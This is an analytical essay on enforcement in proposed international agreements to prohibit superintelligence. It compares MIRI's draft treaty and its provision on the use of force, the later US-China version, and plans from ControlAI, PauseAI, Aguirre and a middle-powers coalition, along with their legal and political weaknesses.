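Members might instead argue that the treaty makes the attack lawful, because the target agreed to the rules when it joined. But under Article 103 of the Charter, a state's obligations to the United Nations prevail over those in any other treaty, even a later one. Koplow adds that lawyers widely regard the ban on force as a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that states can't agree to set it aside. For example, two states can't make slavery legal by signing a treaty.

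Koplow nevertheless concludes that one kind of treaty could validly authorize force against a violator, though he calls it "a close case". The treaty he imagines would abolish nuclear weapons and create a new body, without a veto, that could authorize such force. By joining, a state would consent to a future attack on itself. Koplow argues that the force would not really be "against" that state in the sense of Article 2(4), and that the state exercised its political independence when it signed. He adds that a temporary operation to restore compliance would not take the state's territory.

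Other lawyers disagree about how much a state can sign away. Koplow quotes Louis Henkin, who wrote after the 1989 American invasion of Panama that a treaty permitting such an invasion would be void. David Wippman thought Panama's canal treaties could give the United States a right to use force there, because that right was limited in scope and duration. Article XII is limited in its aims, but the treaty has no end date.

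A 1960 treaty gave Britain, Greece and Turkey each the right to act to restore Cyprus's constitutional order. Turkey cited the treaty when it invaded in 1974, after a coup backed by Greece. The Security Council generally condemned outside interference but did not fundamentally challenge the treaty, so there is some precedent for letting one state act alone with another's prior consent. But the treaty allowed action with the "sole aim" of restoring the previous order, and Turkish troops were still in northern Cyprus when Koplow wrote. The drafters' ban on permanent occupation could fail in the same way.

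Koplow's argument supports the draft less than it might, because he wants a collective decision before anyone uses force. He takes this partly from the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy, which Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations. Baruch wanted to remove the veto for states that broke their nuclear promises, and warned that "to delay may be to die", but he did not propose that each country decide for itself. The September draft already has a Council without a veto. Requiring the Council's approval before an attack on a member would have brought the draft much closer to the arrangement Koplow defends.

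That change would not cover countries that never joined, because Koplow limits his new body's powers to states that have agreed to the treaty. He leaves holdouts to the Security Council or the wider community of nations, much as now. An attacker of such a country could rely only on a claim of self-defense or on the approval of the Security Council, where the target or its ally might have a veto. A former member once agreed that it could remain a target after leaving, but Koplow regards the permanence of such consent as the hardest part of his argument.

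One answer is that the law rarely stops a determined government. Koplow cites counts of between 200 and 690 illegal wars from 1945 to 1989, and two scholars who concluded that the Charter's ban on force is dead. But the drafters can't rely much on this answer, because they want governments to accept a Protective Action as lawful enforcement and to refrain from retaliating. The ban on reprisals doesn't bind a non-member. If a coalition bombed a non-member's data center, that would certainly be an armed attack, and the non-member would have a simpler claim to self-defense than the coalition. The ban could still restrain any of the non-member's allies that had joined the treaty, making the strike less likely to grow into a wider war.

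## November 2025 onward: an agreement led by the United States and China

On November 18, 2025, Scher and colleagues announced a revised version of the September draft. The United States and China are the only members of its council, and either can block the other's proposals. The September draft had a 15-member Executive Council, which could condemn any government, even a great power, with eight votes. The article on the use of force is almost unchanged, so a government that can't get a ruling from the council can still attack without one.

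### Two governments in charge

Under the September proposal, every member would have had a vote in a Conference of the Parties that met at least once a year, set policy and elected ten of the Council's members. Scher and colleagues dropped the Conference in November. The new Council starts with only the United States and China, which can admit other countries. A Coalition Technical Body (CTB) takes over the ISIA's technical work, but national inspectors do much of the checking, and the United States and China each run their own verification program. Council members pay the whole regular budget, which the September proposal split among all members.

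Scher and colleagues argue that no halt can work without the United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI, and that an agreement is easier to adjust when fewer governments have to consent. They also expect each country to insist on doing its own analysis of whether the other is cheating.

| Question | September 2025 draft | November 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who governs? | A conference of all members and a 15-seat Council | The United States and China, which may add others |
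| How does the Council decide? | Usually by majority | By consensus; each member can also veto CTB decisions |
| Who sees the details of permitted training runs? | The ISIA, unless it finds a violation | The CTB, the United States and China |
| Who can change the main text? | All members together; one objection stops a change | The Council alone |
| Who certifies that a threat has ended? | The ISIA | "The coalition" |
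| Who reviews an attack? | The Council, which reports to all members | The Council alone |

Under the new rule on amendments, changes take effect as soon as the United States and China agree on them, and other members can only make recommendations. The two countries could, for example, add new grounds for using force against Brazil after it had joined. Brazil could leave, but it would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender its covered chip clusters. This weakens Koplow's argument that a treaty can make force against a member lawful, because that argument depends on the member's consent.

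Membership is also less attractive than in the book. Yudkowsky and Soares wanted to offer a reluctant nuclear power the same rights as other members. Under the November text, that country would have no vote unless the United States and China admitted it to the Council. Britain, France and Russia would lose the seats the September draft reserved for them. Scher and colleagues accept that powerful countries will join only if it serves their interests. They leave the Council's final membership to the negotiators, though each new Council member would also have a veto.

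Taiwan poses a particular difficulty because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China regards it as Chinese territory. Scher and colleagues hope Taiwan would follow the agreement without joining, as it does with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it accepts inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. This approach could be harder to apply to chips. Members normally refuse to sell chipmaking equipment to non-members, and the Council must approve even sales between members by consensus. China could therefore block sales of new machines to Taiwan's factories, and the United States could block sales to China's.

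### Article XII, nearly word for word

In both versions, a member needs "credible evidence" to attack but does not need anyone's permission. The limits on conquest and the ban on reprisals also remain.

Scher and colleagues replaced "shall" with the present tense, so that Protective Actions now "are preceded by" sanctions and similar measures. The change seems to be one of style, although treaty drafters usually write "shall" to mark a binding duty. Scher and colleagues made the same change in much of the agreement, though "shall" remains in some provisions. In a May 2026 summary of the agreement, MIRI still writes that Article XII "obliges" members to limit the harm they cause.

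The important differences concern what happens after an attack begins. Under the September version, the attacker had to stop once the ISIA certified that the forbidden work had ended. Under the November version, the certificate comes from "the coalition", meaning all the members acting through the Council and the CTB, but the text doesn't specify which of these bodies issues it. The Council still reviews every attack but no longer reports to a conference of all members, so a small country bombed by another member would lose the agreement's only forum where every member government would have heard the Council's findings.

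### Can either power block a finding against itself?

An Executive Council member accused of violating the agreement can apparently block a finding against itself. Under Article III, "all proactive Executive Council decisions require consensus among members", and a proposal without consensus fails. The agreement doesn't define "proactive", so a lawyer might argue that the rule doesn't cover findings about past violations. But the agreement contains no other voting rule for such findings and doesn't require an accused member to step aside. The UN Charter is a little stricter, since a Security Council member must abstain from votes on the peaceful settlement of its own disputes, although it can still veto enforcement.

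If American intelligence reported a hidden cluster in China, China could block a challenge inspection. It could also stop the Council from finding a violation, ordering extra monitoring, calling for sanctions or recommending Protective Actions. The United States could do the same if China accused it. MIRI describes the Council as a possible "neutral arbitrator". That description may be fair when the two powers judge a third country, but not when they judge each other.

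Under the November text, a veto can block several peaceful and collective remedies but not an attack, because Article XII never required the Council's approval for one. The United States could still strike the suspected site based on its own intelligence, without the inspection that might have shown the intelligence to be wrong. It could then block a finding that the strike was disproportionate. If the CTB is the body that certifies the end of a threat, the United States could veto that certificate too. The attack would then end only when inspectors had verified the surrender or destruction of the chips, or when the United States decided that the danger had passed.

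Scher and colleagues have a reasonable defense, which is that great powers might refuse to join any agreement that let other countries outvote them on their own security. They cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, under which the United States and the Soviet Union verified each other's compliance. The United States withdrew from that treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of violating it. That outcome was tolerable, but if a dispute ended the halt in the same way, the United States and China could resume racing toward superintelligence.

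A rule that the accused member must step aside would not solve the problem either, because the Council has only two members and the accuser would become the sole judge. The agreement would need a larger Council or an independent panel.

### A path in six stages

The September drafters advised against starting with smaller steps that merely kept the option of a shutdown open, because they thought the situation was "already clearly out-of-hand". In November, Scher and colleagues included an appendix on how governments might build up to the agreement gradually:

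1. The American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration. They promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against power grids, hospitals, banks or elections, and they begin tracking chips and research.
2. The two governments set up secure channels between senior officials, tell each other every year about their most consequential AI systems, and give notice of major training runs.
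3. They negotiate binding limits and test ways of verifying how chips are used.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Countries use the time to work on AI alignment and on problems such as unemployment and concentrated power.
6. The world builds superintelligence safely.

Scher and colleagues call this a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation. But they argue that arms control has usually developed in stages, and that a gradual approach lets governments act before they are willing to accept the whole agreement. They have the same goal as before but have become more patient about how to reach it.

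Article XII would apply only from the fourth stage. Until then, a country that broke a promise would face ordinary diplomacy, and companies could keep training larger models. The appendix has no dates, which is a problem because the paper warns that delay means more chips to find and better algorithms to control.

MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, also favors starting with a small agreement. In an interview on the Clearer Thinking podcast, *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), he suggested that the United States and China first agree to keep models with dangerous capabilities from being freely downloadable. His example was Anthropic's Mythos, which he thought was at least as good as most human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Such a deal would be easy to verify, since anyone can see whether a company has released a model. He hoped its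 success would lead to notices of training runs and then to controls on chips, but didn't think the two countries had 10 or 20 years to build up slowly.

### Countries that stay outside

Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the United States and China to attract nearly every other country. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to outsiders, as in September. Outsiders could still rent chips in member states over the internet, monitored by the CTB, though Scher and colleagues suggest that members could end this too. One incentive they list for joining is the freedom to make and own chips "without a protective response from other states". This means that a country that joins and obeys the rules can keep its chip factories without fear of an attack, so the incentive is the removal of a threat rather than a new benefit.

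In a separate post on countries that stay outside, MIRI suggests more ordinary rewards. Members could use the coalition's computing clusters for socially useful work. Richer members would share costs with poorer ones, and the United States and China would pay for much of the early monitoring, when it is most expensive.

The post also sets out penalties. Members could ban imports of an outsider's AI services, restrict its supply of raw materials and sabotage its forbidden research. Researchers who moved abroad to continue banned work would risk arrest. The coalition would pay former AI developers to do safer research, making them more expensive for an outsider to hire.

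MIRI wants these measures partly because a country outside the agreement can weaken the halt without coming close to superintelligence. Its companies could sell AI services more cheaply by ignoring the safety rules, and companies in member states would then press their own governments to leave. A member state could also move secret research there, and even a few experts who emigrated there could greatly help a small program.

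MIRI also expects chips in countries outside the agreement to wear out or become obsolete, since members would not supply replacements. But that takes years, and 10,000 H100 chips could exceed the agreement's training limit in 28 hours. MIRI recognizes this difficulty and calls it "vital" that countries with very large numbers of advanced chips join. Its policy is much more promising against a country that starts with few chips than against one that already has large data centers.

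MIRI describes a gradual escalation against a country that still pursued superintelligence, from sanctions to cyber operations and then to seizing or disabling hardware. Article XII, by contrast, doesn't rank the forcible measures. No member has to take part in an attack, because Article I requires members only to assist "reasonable measures" against outsiders or not interfere with them.

The post cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can treat countries that seek dangerous technology. Sanctions did not stop North Korea, however, and sabotage did not settle the dispute with Iran.

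### Deterring a builder or defeating one

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025), published on November 24, six days after the team announced the agreement, likens the agreement to a wartime alliance. In the essay, Abecassis points out that rivals have often joined forces against a greater danger. Athens and Sparta fought Persia together. Churchill, a lifelong anti-communist, sided with the Soviet Union against Hitler, and China's Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to resist Japan. Abecassis argues that the United States and China could cooperate too, even at great expense, if they came to see superintelligence as at least as dangerous as the Nazis. At its peak, the Second World War cost the United States more than 40% of its annual output, and he expects a halt to cost far less.

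He contrasts such coalitions, which exist to defeat a threat, with NATO, which exists to deter an attack. He imagines a world in which one of the two powers is fairly sure that superintelligence would kill everyone, and the other has enough doubt to hesitate. Some other governments and companies oppose the halt, and a few of them want unlimited wealth and power whatever the risk. He writes that there are enough such powerful actors that "they cannot be deterred". He concludes that societies that want to survive must defeat these actors' projects and make it impossible for anyone to build superintelligence by unsafe methods. In a footnote he allows that it may be enough for worried governments to fear that such actors exist.

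In the notes to Article XII, however, which Abecassis co-wrote, Scher and colleagues write that "this deterrence regime is core to the effectiveness of the agreement". They want force to be available so that deterrence holds even against people who wrongly believe that superintelligence would benefit them, much the same people whom Abecassis considers impossible to deter.

The two positions are compatible up to a point. A government can deter a rival by threatening to punish it or by convincing it that the attempt will fail. The threat of punishment may not deter a leader who expects superintelligence to make him unbeatable. He might still hold back if he thought that other countries would notice his data center and destroy it before the training run was finished. The notes to Article V call this "deterrence-by-denial". The ability to find and disable chips would both discourage most governments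 and stop the rest, and MIRI combines the two when it writes that the coalition can "deter, detect, and if needed, disrupt" forbidden projects. Stopping a project need not mean war, because a project without chips may fail by itself.

But the two texts create different expectations about how often members will use force. If deterrence is central, the agreement works best when nobody invokes Article XII. If some powerful actors can't be deterred, members should expect to invoke it, and the months they spend on sanctions may only give the builder more time. The comparison with war also fits badly with the limits in Article XII. The Allies demanded Germany's unconditional surrender and then occupied the country, whereas the agreement forbids using an attack as a pretext for regime change and bans permanent occupation. Abecassis doesn't propose relaxing these limits, but a government that saw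 itself as fighting a war might find them hard to respect.

He also recommends "the threat of enforcement to gain compliance". In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that a warning to a holdout was "not a threat to force compliance". The essay's wording is more candid, since sanctions and trade bans are meant to change what a government does.

The analogy is weakest on how long the agreement would last. Abecassis wants it to help people judge a plan that might have to survive for decades, but none of his seven historical coalitions lasted more than about ten years. He notes that coalitions last only as long as their threat does. The danger from an invading army stays obvious, but a successful halt might make superintelligence seem less urgent each year. He concedes that the threat may not look clear or external, though he expects it to become clearer with time. In his scenario, the power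 that is only half convinced could also veto anything the Council does.

### How the halt would end

The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest possible conditions for lifting the restrictions: years of success in solving alignment problems, a consensus that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious AI project under global monitoring. The agreement's articles include none of these conditions.

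Some researchers who also want governments to control the race object that the plan therefore offers no way to end the halt. They prefer what they call a controlled takeoff, in which governments slow AI development but keep building stronger systems for as long as they can control them. Safety researchers would study these systems and use them as assistants. They argue that a ban on most AI research would slow the work that is supposed to make the halt unnecessary. They also doubt that a halt would last for decades, and such agreements often broke down in war games they have run. If that happened before anyone had solved alignment, the race would resume with much less safety research done than under a controlled takeoff.

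Defenders of the agreement reply that the governing body could relax the rules once someone made a convincing case that a system was safe. They think people then could judge this better than anyone can now. Researchers who needed more computing power could ask for it, and Article IV already allows exceptions for safety evaluations. The critics answer that once the governing body starts approving stronger systems, the halt has become a controlled takeoff. That seems right, so much of the dispute is about timing and how much safety research governments should allow in the meantime.

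The timing depends on whether AI can help solve alignment, which Scher and colleagues doubt. Early systems may not be able to solve the problem quickly, and stronger systems would have a better chance but be more dangerous. Researchers would have to either align the stronger systems first or get useful work out of misaligned ones. Scher and colleagues think this approach might work but call it "an irresponsible gamble".

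The agreement allows the halt to be lifted, though not quickly. The CTB could raise the training limits if neither the United States nor China objected. Article I forbids superintelligence "by any means", so the last of the six stages would require an amendment, which the two countries could adopt together and either could block. Amendment is easier than under the September text, which would have let any member block it. But no clause obliges the Council to consider lifting the halt once the world is ready. The only scheduled discussion of the agreement as a whole is a review conference every three years.

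Members also keep their right to attack for as long as the halt lasts, and the halt has no end date. Scher and colleagues foresee a worse possible ending, in which leaders fear a secret project so much that they consider abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

Bourgon has a shorter period in mind. In the Clearer Thinking interview, he called the agreement "kind of a stopgap" that might hold back the most advanced AI for about 10 or 20 years. He didn't think it would work for 50 years, because researchers would keep finding more efficient methods, and someone might eventually build a very powerful system on a few home computers. He also thought it was impossible to prevent superintelligence forever.

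### MIRI's language in 2026

In its May 2026 summary, MIRI presents the agreement as a way to prevent wars over AI. It argues that countries aware of the danger may attack anyone who tries to build superintelligence, with or without an agreement. The draft therefore "seeks to avert military conflict by supplying feasible alternatives", such as verification, a procedure for settling disputes and an orderly way to leave the agreement. If these fail, it "acknowledges the right of states to conduct narrow, targeted cyber and military operations" against the facilities involved.

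The argument is sensible, since a government that can inspect a suspicious data center has less reason to bomb it. It would be stronger if the accused power could not veto the inspection. The word "acknowledges" suggests that states already have this right, which many international lawyers would dispute. Article XII itself "authorizes" Protective Actions, and MIRI also uses that verb later in the summary.

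In other ways, too, the summary makes the agreement seem more restrictive about force than it is. According to MIRI, members may use force only "in emergencies or after exhausting the alternatives", but Article XII requires only that they try other approaches first, not that they exhaust them. MIRI mentions the duty to minimize collateral harm without its qualification, "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". It also leaves out the promise not to retaliate and the rule that a country remains a possible target after withdrawing. MIRI does warn readers that a short summary has to omit a lot.

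MIRI also writes that the Council will consist of the United States and China "initially and perhaps ultimately". In November 2025, Scher and colleagues had anticipated that other powerful states might join. They published the agreement in conference proceedings in July 2026 and wrote in the abstract that the political will for it did not yet exist.

Bourgon did not mention military action in his interview, also from May 2026. The interviewer asked how easily a country could cheat, but not what would happen to one that did. Bourgon talked about inspectors and tamper-resistant chips, and said that if a data center disappeared from monitoring, other countries would at least "know where to look and know who to contact".

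He also rejected an international police state and put some hope in social pressure. He said tens of thousands of people could alter the genes of human embryos, but scientists who do so lose their funding and their colleagues' respect. A similar taboo might discourage many AI researchers, but it would probably do much less to restrain a government that expected superintelligence to make it dominant, which is the case Article XII is meant to address.

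In 2024 Bourgon had asked for an agreement "with actual teeth", and a month before the interview Yudkowsky had openly acknowledged that the treaty was an invocation of force. In 2026 the two men seem to differ only in emphasis, since MIRI's summary from the same month as the interview still includes the right to attack.

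## How allied groups wrote enforcement into their own plans

Other groups that want superintelligence prohibited have written much less about force than MIRI has. Most of their plans describe what would happen to a company that broke the rules, but not what would happen to a country. The exceptions come from people around ControlAI, a London campaign group, who since late 2025 have claimed a right of self-defense against states that pursue superintelligence.

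### ControlAI's early plans

Andrea Miotti, who founded ControlAI, co-wrote a draft treaty in November 2023, eight months after the TIME essay. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) would ban the development of AI systems above an agreed amount of computation. Members would report their large concentrations of advanced chips and later negotiate over an international agency to enforce the cap. Article XII commits members to settle disagreements about the treaty "by negotiation or by other peaceful means", a phrase that also appears in the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. No other plan here comes as close to ruling out force, but the clause doesn't cover disputes with countries that never joined.

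In 2024, ControlAI published *A Narrow Path*, a broader plan meant to stop anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. In Phase 0, countries would immediately use their own laws to ban AI systems that improve other AI systems, ban systems that can escape from their environment, and require licenses for large models. Phase 1 would add international institutions to keep rivalry between states or a rogue project from undoing these measures. Phase 2 would develop the science needed to build powerful AI that people can control.

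Phase 0 of *A Narrow Path* would penalize both companies and individuals. National regulators, independent of politicians, could stop a training run, permanently revoke a license, and have staff dismissed or prosecuted. In extreme cases they could dissolve a company and auction its assets. In an emergency, the developer or its supplier of computing power would be responsible for shutting down a dangerous model. A reader pointed out that these companies might hesitate because a shutdown would cost them a lot of money, and asked why the regulator shouldn't control the switch. The reader later concluded that the arrangement was probably a stopgap until chips had suitable controls built in.

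In its summary of the plan, ControlAI named no penalties for a state that broke the rules and did not mention military force. It wanted a response that was "coordinated rather than unilaterally imposed", because it thought it would be dangerous for one country to impose a halt on the others. This objection would presumably apply to a strike by a single government, which MIRI's Article XII allows, but not to force used by a coalition.

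One critic, who examined the plan from the standpoint of Chinese politics, thought it addressed the risk of defection too late, only after the treaty was in place. China would have less to lose by leaving once it could make its own advanced chips. The critic suggested strict sanctions or trade restrictions, along with rewards such as access to chips and a prominent role in joint research.

The same critic warned that local officials might protect a laboratory from Beijing's own regulators. During China's campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors until the central government sent inspection teams. This kind of cheating would also be a problem for MIRI's agreement, because a foreign strike on such a laboratory would hit a country whose government may have been trying to comply.

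### PauseAI's treaty

PauseAI, a grassroots movement that organizes protests, wants a pause that would end if researchers learned to build powerful systems safely and keep them under democratic control. The October 2024 version of its proposal (PauseAI, 2024) applied the pause to general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. A system would count if it had more than 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), used more than 10^25 FLOP in training, or seemed likely to exceed GPT-4's abilities. The FLOP limit is ten times as high as MIRI's Strict Threshold. PauseAI accepted that alignment might be unsolvable, in which case it thought nobody should ever train such systems.

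PauseAI proposed an agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which would have to approve training runs above a certain size before they began and new models before their release. To detect secret runs, governments could track GPUs, inspect data centers and chip factories, monitor energy use, follow financial transactions and reward whistleblowers. PauseAI also foresaw a time when anyone could train a superintelligence for a few thousand dollars. It therefore suggested limits on publishing better training algorithms, and thought governments could enforce these limits as they enforce bans on illegal pornography. Yudkowsky and Soares called for a research ban in their book almost a year later.

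The only legal penalty in PauseAI's earlier proposal was for developers, who would be liable for crimes people committed with their models. The proposal called for every member of the United Nations to sign the treaty but did not explain what would happen if one refused, and it did not discuss force. In the next version, from February 2025, PauseAI (2025) asked for a faster treaty process that no single country could veto. A country could still refuse to join, and the new version included no penalty for refusing.

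### Aguirre's controls inside the chips

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist, leads the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause. His *Keep the Future Human*, first posted in November 2023 and revised in March 2025, argues against building superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI). By AGI he means a system that combines high intelligence, generality and autonomy. He would still allow powerful tools that lack one of these properties, such as a self-driving car, which is autonomous but narrow.

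In the chapter *How to not build AGI*, he writes that the United States and China must each decide for their own reasons not to build superintelligence. An agreement with strong verification would then assure each that the other was keeping to that decision. He proposes an initial cap of 10^27 FLOP on the computation behind any AI output, and a cap of 10^20 operations per second on how fast a system may run.

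These limits are much looser than MIRI's. The first is 1,000 times the Strict Threshold and about twice the compute used to train Grok 4, the largest known training run of 2025, so it would have allowed that run. The second would let one system run on about 100,000 H100 chips at once, assuming the chip speed that Scher and colleagues use.

Aguirre relies on the chips for much of the enforcement. Many phones already contain hardware that accepts only approved software and can lock the device if someone steals it. An AI chip with similar hardware could perform a fixed amount of work under a license and then need new permission to continue. If the licensing authority withheld permission, the model would stop. The chip could also work only in an approved location, or connect only to other chips on an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster. He expects such controls to help prevent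 cheating by companies "or even countries".

Chip locks could do some of what MIRI leaves to force, since a state would not need to bomb a data center whose chips had stopped working. Aguirre says the relevant chips already have enough hardware for a first version, but in 2024 Scher and Thiergart expected related methods to take two to five years. A state that made its own chips could also leave the locks out.

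Aguirre's other penalties apply to developers. Anyone who built or operated an AGI would face strict liability, so a victim would not have to prove negligence, and each company involved could be liable for the full damages. Some individuals could face criminal charges, and judges could order a company to stop training. He hopes the personal risk to executives would persuade companies not to build AGI until they could make it safe. That risk would do much less to deter a government that ran its own project, and his key provisions include neither sanctions nor military action against one.

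### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, a one-sentence call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and controlled, and the public strongly supported building it. According to *From Slaves to Synths* (2026), about 68,000 people signed the statement in late 2025.

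The Statement doesn't specify who would enforce the prohibition or how. MIRI's team has since presented its own agreement as a description of how such a prohibition could work. Signatories of the Statement endorsed its aim and its two conditions for lifting the ban, but they may or may not support the agreement's Article XII.

| Document | What it would stop | Who enforces it | Penalties named | Military force |
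|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path* | Superintelligence, for 20 years | National regulators, then international institutions | Loss of license, prosecution, closure of a company | No mention in ControlAI's summary |
| PauseAI | General AI more powerful than GPT-4, until it is safe | An international agency | Liability for crimes committed with a model | No mention |
| Aguirre | AGI and superintelligence | Regulators, courts and controls in chips | Civil and sometimes criminal liability | Not among his key provisions |
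| Statement on Superintelligence | Superintelligence, until both conditions hold | Not specified | None | No mention |

None of these four texts rejects military force, so they aren't evidence of opposition to what MIRI wrote. Scher and colleagues point out that agreements of this kind often leave force implicit. But a government that adopted one of these plans would still have to decide what to do about a country that ignored it.

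### A coalition without the superpowers

MIRI's agreement begins with the United States and China. In late 2025, Amadori and colleagues proposed in *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* that other countries begin without them. They use "middle powers" to mean states that can't compete seriously in a race to superintelligence and can't stop the superpowers on their own.

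The proposal builds on the team's earlier paper, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*. In it they argued that once AI automates the main bottlenecks in AI research, the country with the best AI will also improve it fastest, so its lead will grow until it can overpower everyone else. A middle power might ally itself with a superpower and hope that, if the superpower wins, it will respect its ally's sovereignty. They call this the "Vassal's Wager". Even this works only if the superpower keeps control of its AI. They conclude that most middle powers would do better to join together and prevent any country, including an ally, from building superintelligence.

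The agreement would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population, so no country would have to antagonize a superpower while the coalition was too weak to matter. The European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia together have roughly 30% of world output but less than 10% of the world's people, so the coalition would also need India or several other populous countries, such as Indonesia, Nigeria and Brazil.

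Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and stop buying AI services from them. Any country could escape these restrictions by accepting a verification system. As an example of such a system, Amadori and colleagues point to Articles IV to IX of MIRI's proposal, which include the rules on training, chips and research. Their list omits Article XII, and their proposal has its own provisions on force.

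If a country pursued increasingly dangerous AI research outside the system, members would move from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. Members would agree in advance which activity triggered which penalty, so the United States or China would know what to expect. They would also impose the penalties together, which would spread any retaliation across the coalition. Article XII, by contrast, doesn't require members to act together.

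Amadori and colleagues hope that trade restrictions will draw in more countries, since each new member makes it more expensive to stay out. Eventually one superpower might join because doing so would badly weaken its rival, leaving that rival isolated as the last holdout. The plan could work because middle powers control important parts of the chip supply chain, such as ASML's machines. But a superpower that already had large data centers could keep using them for years. A superpower would also join only if it valued a halt more than its own chance of winning.

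### What military deterrence adds

The last measure is force. Members would recognize "egregiously dangerous" AI research as an imminent threat "tantamount to an armed attack", and could then claim a right of self-defense in extreme cases. In their summary, Amadori and colleagues don't specify which weapons a member might use or who would decide which cases were extreme.

This wording addresses Article 51 of the UN Charter more directly than MIRI's does, because it treats the research itself as equivalent to an attack. It also covers a narrower set of cases, whereas a training run just above MIRI's limit could expose a country to attack under Article XII. But only the members would have agreed to this definition of an attack. The United States and China would not have accepted it, and either could veto a Security Council resolution that endorsed it.

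Here the middle powers would be threatening countries much stronger than themselves. In Yudkowsky's proposals, by contrast, the great powers act against a holdout, and in the deterrence theory of Hendrycks and colleagues, rivals in the race sabotage each other. The strikes that MIRI cites as precedents, such as those on Iraq and Iran, were all by stronger states against weaker ones.

Amadori and colleagues admit that economic pressure may fail if the agreement comes too late. A superpower that believed superintelligence was within reach might accept enormous temporary losses for a chance of total victory, and members would then probably need "more extreme measures". A reader raised the same problem, supposing that American or Chinese leaders expected superintelligence in two to five years. One of the authors replied that the proposal included self-defense for this reason, and doubted that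 a coalition could form early enough to avoid using any of its penalties. The author thought that sanctions might at least slow the superpowers' projects while the middle powers took military deterrence more seriously, and that such deterrence had a good chance of working.

The reply did not explain how it would work against a country with thousands of nuclear weapons. A middle power might find covert sabotage more realistic than an airstrike but would still have to expect retaliation.

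### Pressure on one member at a time

The same reader also objected that Washington could pressure the coalition's members individually and offer them incentives to leave early. Many likely members depend on American protection, so the United States could, for instance, threaten to withdraw troops from one country and offer another a tariff exemption. The plan to share the costs of retaliation works only while the members stay together.

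The author agreed that the problem was real and said the team had not had time to address it in the first version. One possible remedy was a very heavy penalty for members that defected. But the author thought the coalition would ultimately depend on how strongly its governments believed in the danger. A government that joined for superficial reasons might easily give in. Leaders would be much less tempted by a bribe if they thought that, even in the best case, superintelligence would end with the United States dismantling their state.

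The second part of this answer is more convincing than the first. A heavy exit penalty would discourage members from leaving, but it would also discourage cautious governments from joining, and the coalition needs many of them to reach its threshold. Strong conviction would make governments more willing to join and to stay. Few governments have it now, but the author hoped public campaigns could change this.

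Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, calls the proposal an "all-in strategy with no off-ramps" that greatly rewards any member that defects. He summarizes it as middle powers threatening to sabotage an ally's critical digital infrastructure, and thinks it would be impossible to persuade such different governments to accept it. He also warns that even promoting it could do harm, because Americans would see foreigners trying to regulate their economy without American voters' consent, and middle powers would distrust advisers who wanted them to sacrifice their own interests for a global cause.

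Yet Leicht calls the paper "admirably honest", because he thinks nothing milder could achieve what the Statement on Superintelligence seems to call for. He would prefer safety groups to help middle powers defend themselves against the misuse of AI and protect their economies. This is sensible advice if those countries can't influence what the superpowers build. But if Amadori and colleagues are right about superintelligence, better defenses would not save a middle power from it. Leicht concedes that countries with a strong position in the chip supply chain have real leverage, although he thinks using it would be economically suicidal.

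### Prohibiting superintelligence or banning data centers

By April 2026 some people in the United States wanted to ban building new data centers. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation*, Leahy and Alfour explained why ControlAI did not support such a ban and why it opposed deregulating AI.

They argued that a domestic ban on data center construction would not prevent superintelligence. Companies could spend the money on better algorithms and run them in existing data centers. They cited an estimate that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, may have cost about $43,000 to train, and that an equivalent model now costs about $73. Companies could also build in other countries, such as the United Arab Emirates, and Chinese companies would continue anyway.

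Leahy and Alfour distinguish superintelligence from its "precursors", which include computing power and existing AI systems. They would welcome a ban on superintelligence by a single country, because an uncontrollable system threatens the country that builds it. But precursors are useful for science, business and war, so a country that gave them up alone would weaken itself. They therefore want international agreements to restrict precursors, with provisions that take effect only after enough countries have joined. Yudkowsky and Soares also oppose a halt by one country alone, so on this point Leahy and Alfour disagree more with supporters of a domestic ban than with MIRI.

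ControlAI's 2024 summary had no penalties for states, but Leahy and Alfour suggest several in this essay. Countries that built data centers above a certain level could face export controls. Countries that automated too much of their economy, or gave general-purpose AI a role in military command, might face sanctions, tariffs or embargoes. These limits on use go further than MIRI's agreement, which lets people continue to use existing models. Leahy and Alfour don't define how much automation is too much, and a government might find it hard to accept foreign limits on how its own businesses work.

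They also want governments to recognize a "legitimate right to self-defense" against countries that pursue superintelligence. They don't mention airstrikes or any other particular means, but they clearly imply force, because they list self-defense after sanctions and embargoes among the consequences for countries that break the agreement. MIRI used similar language about its own agreement a month later.

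In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently in the United States and pause advanced AI until regulations were in place, according to the OECD's *US Lawmakers Propose Ban and Criminal Penalties for Superintelligent AI Development* (2026). The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Sanders's office lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals, similar to the existing penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. A federal agency would monitor the most advanced systems and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

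The bill would commit the United States to seek international agreements, work with allies and use measures such as export controls. The summary doesn't mention military action. ControlAI's argument would support the ban on superintelligence even if no other country followed, but the pause on advanced AI would probably count as giving up a precursor to superintelligence unilaterally.
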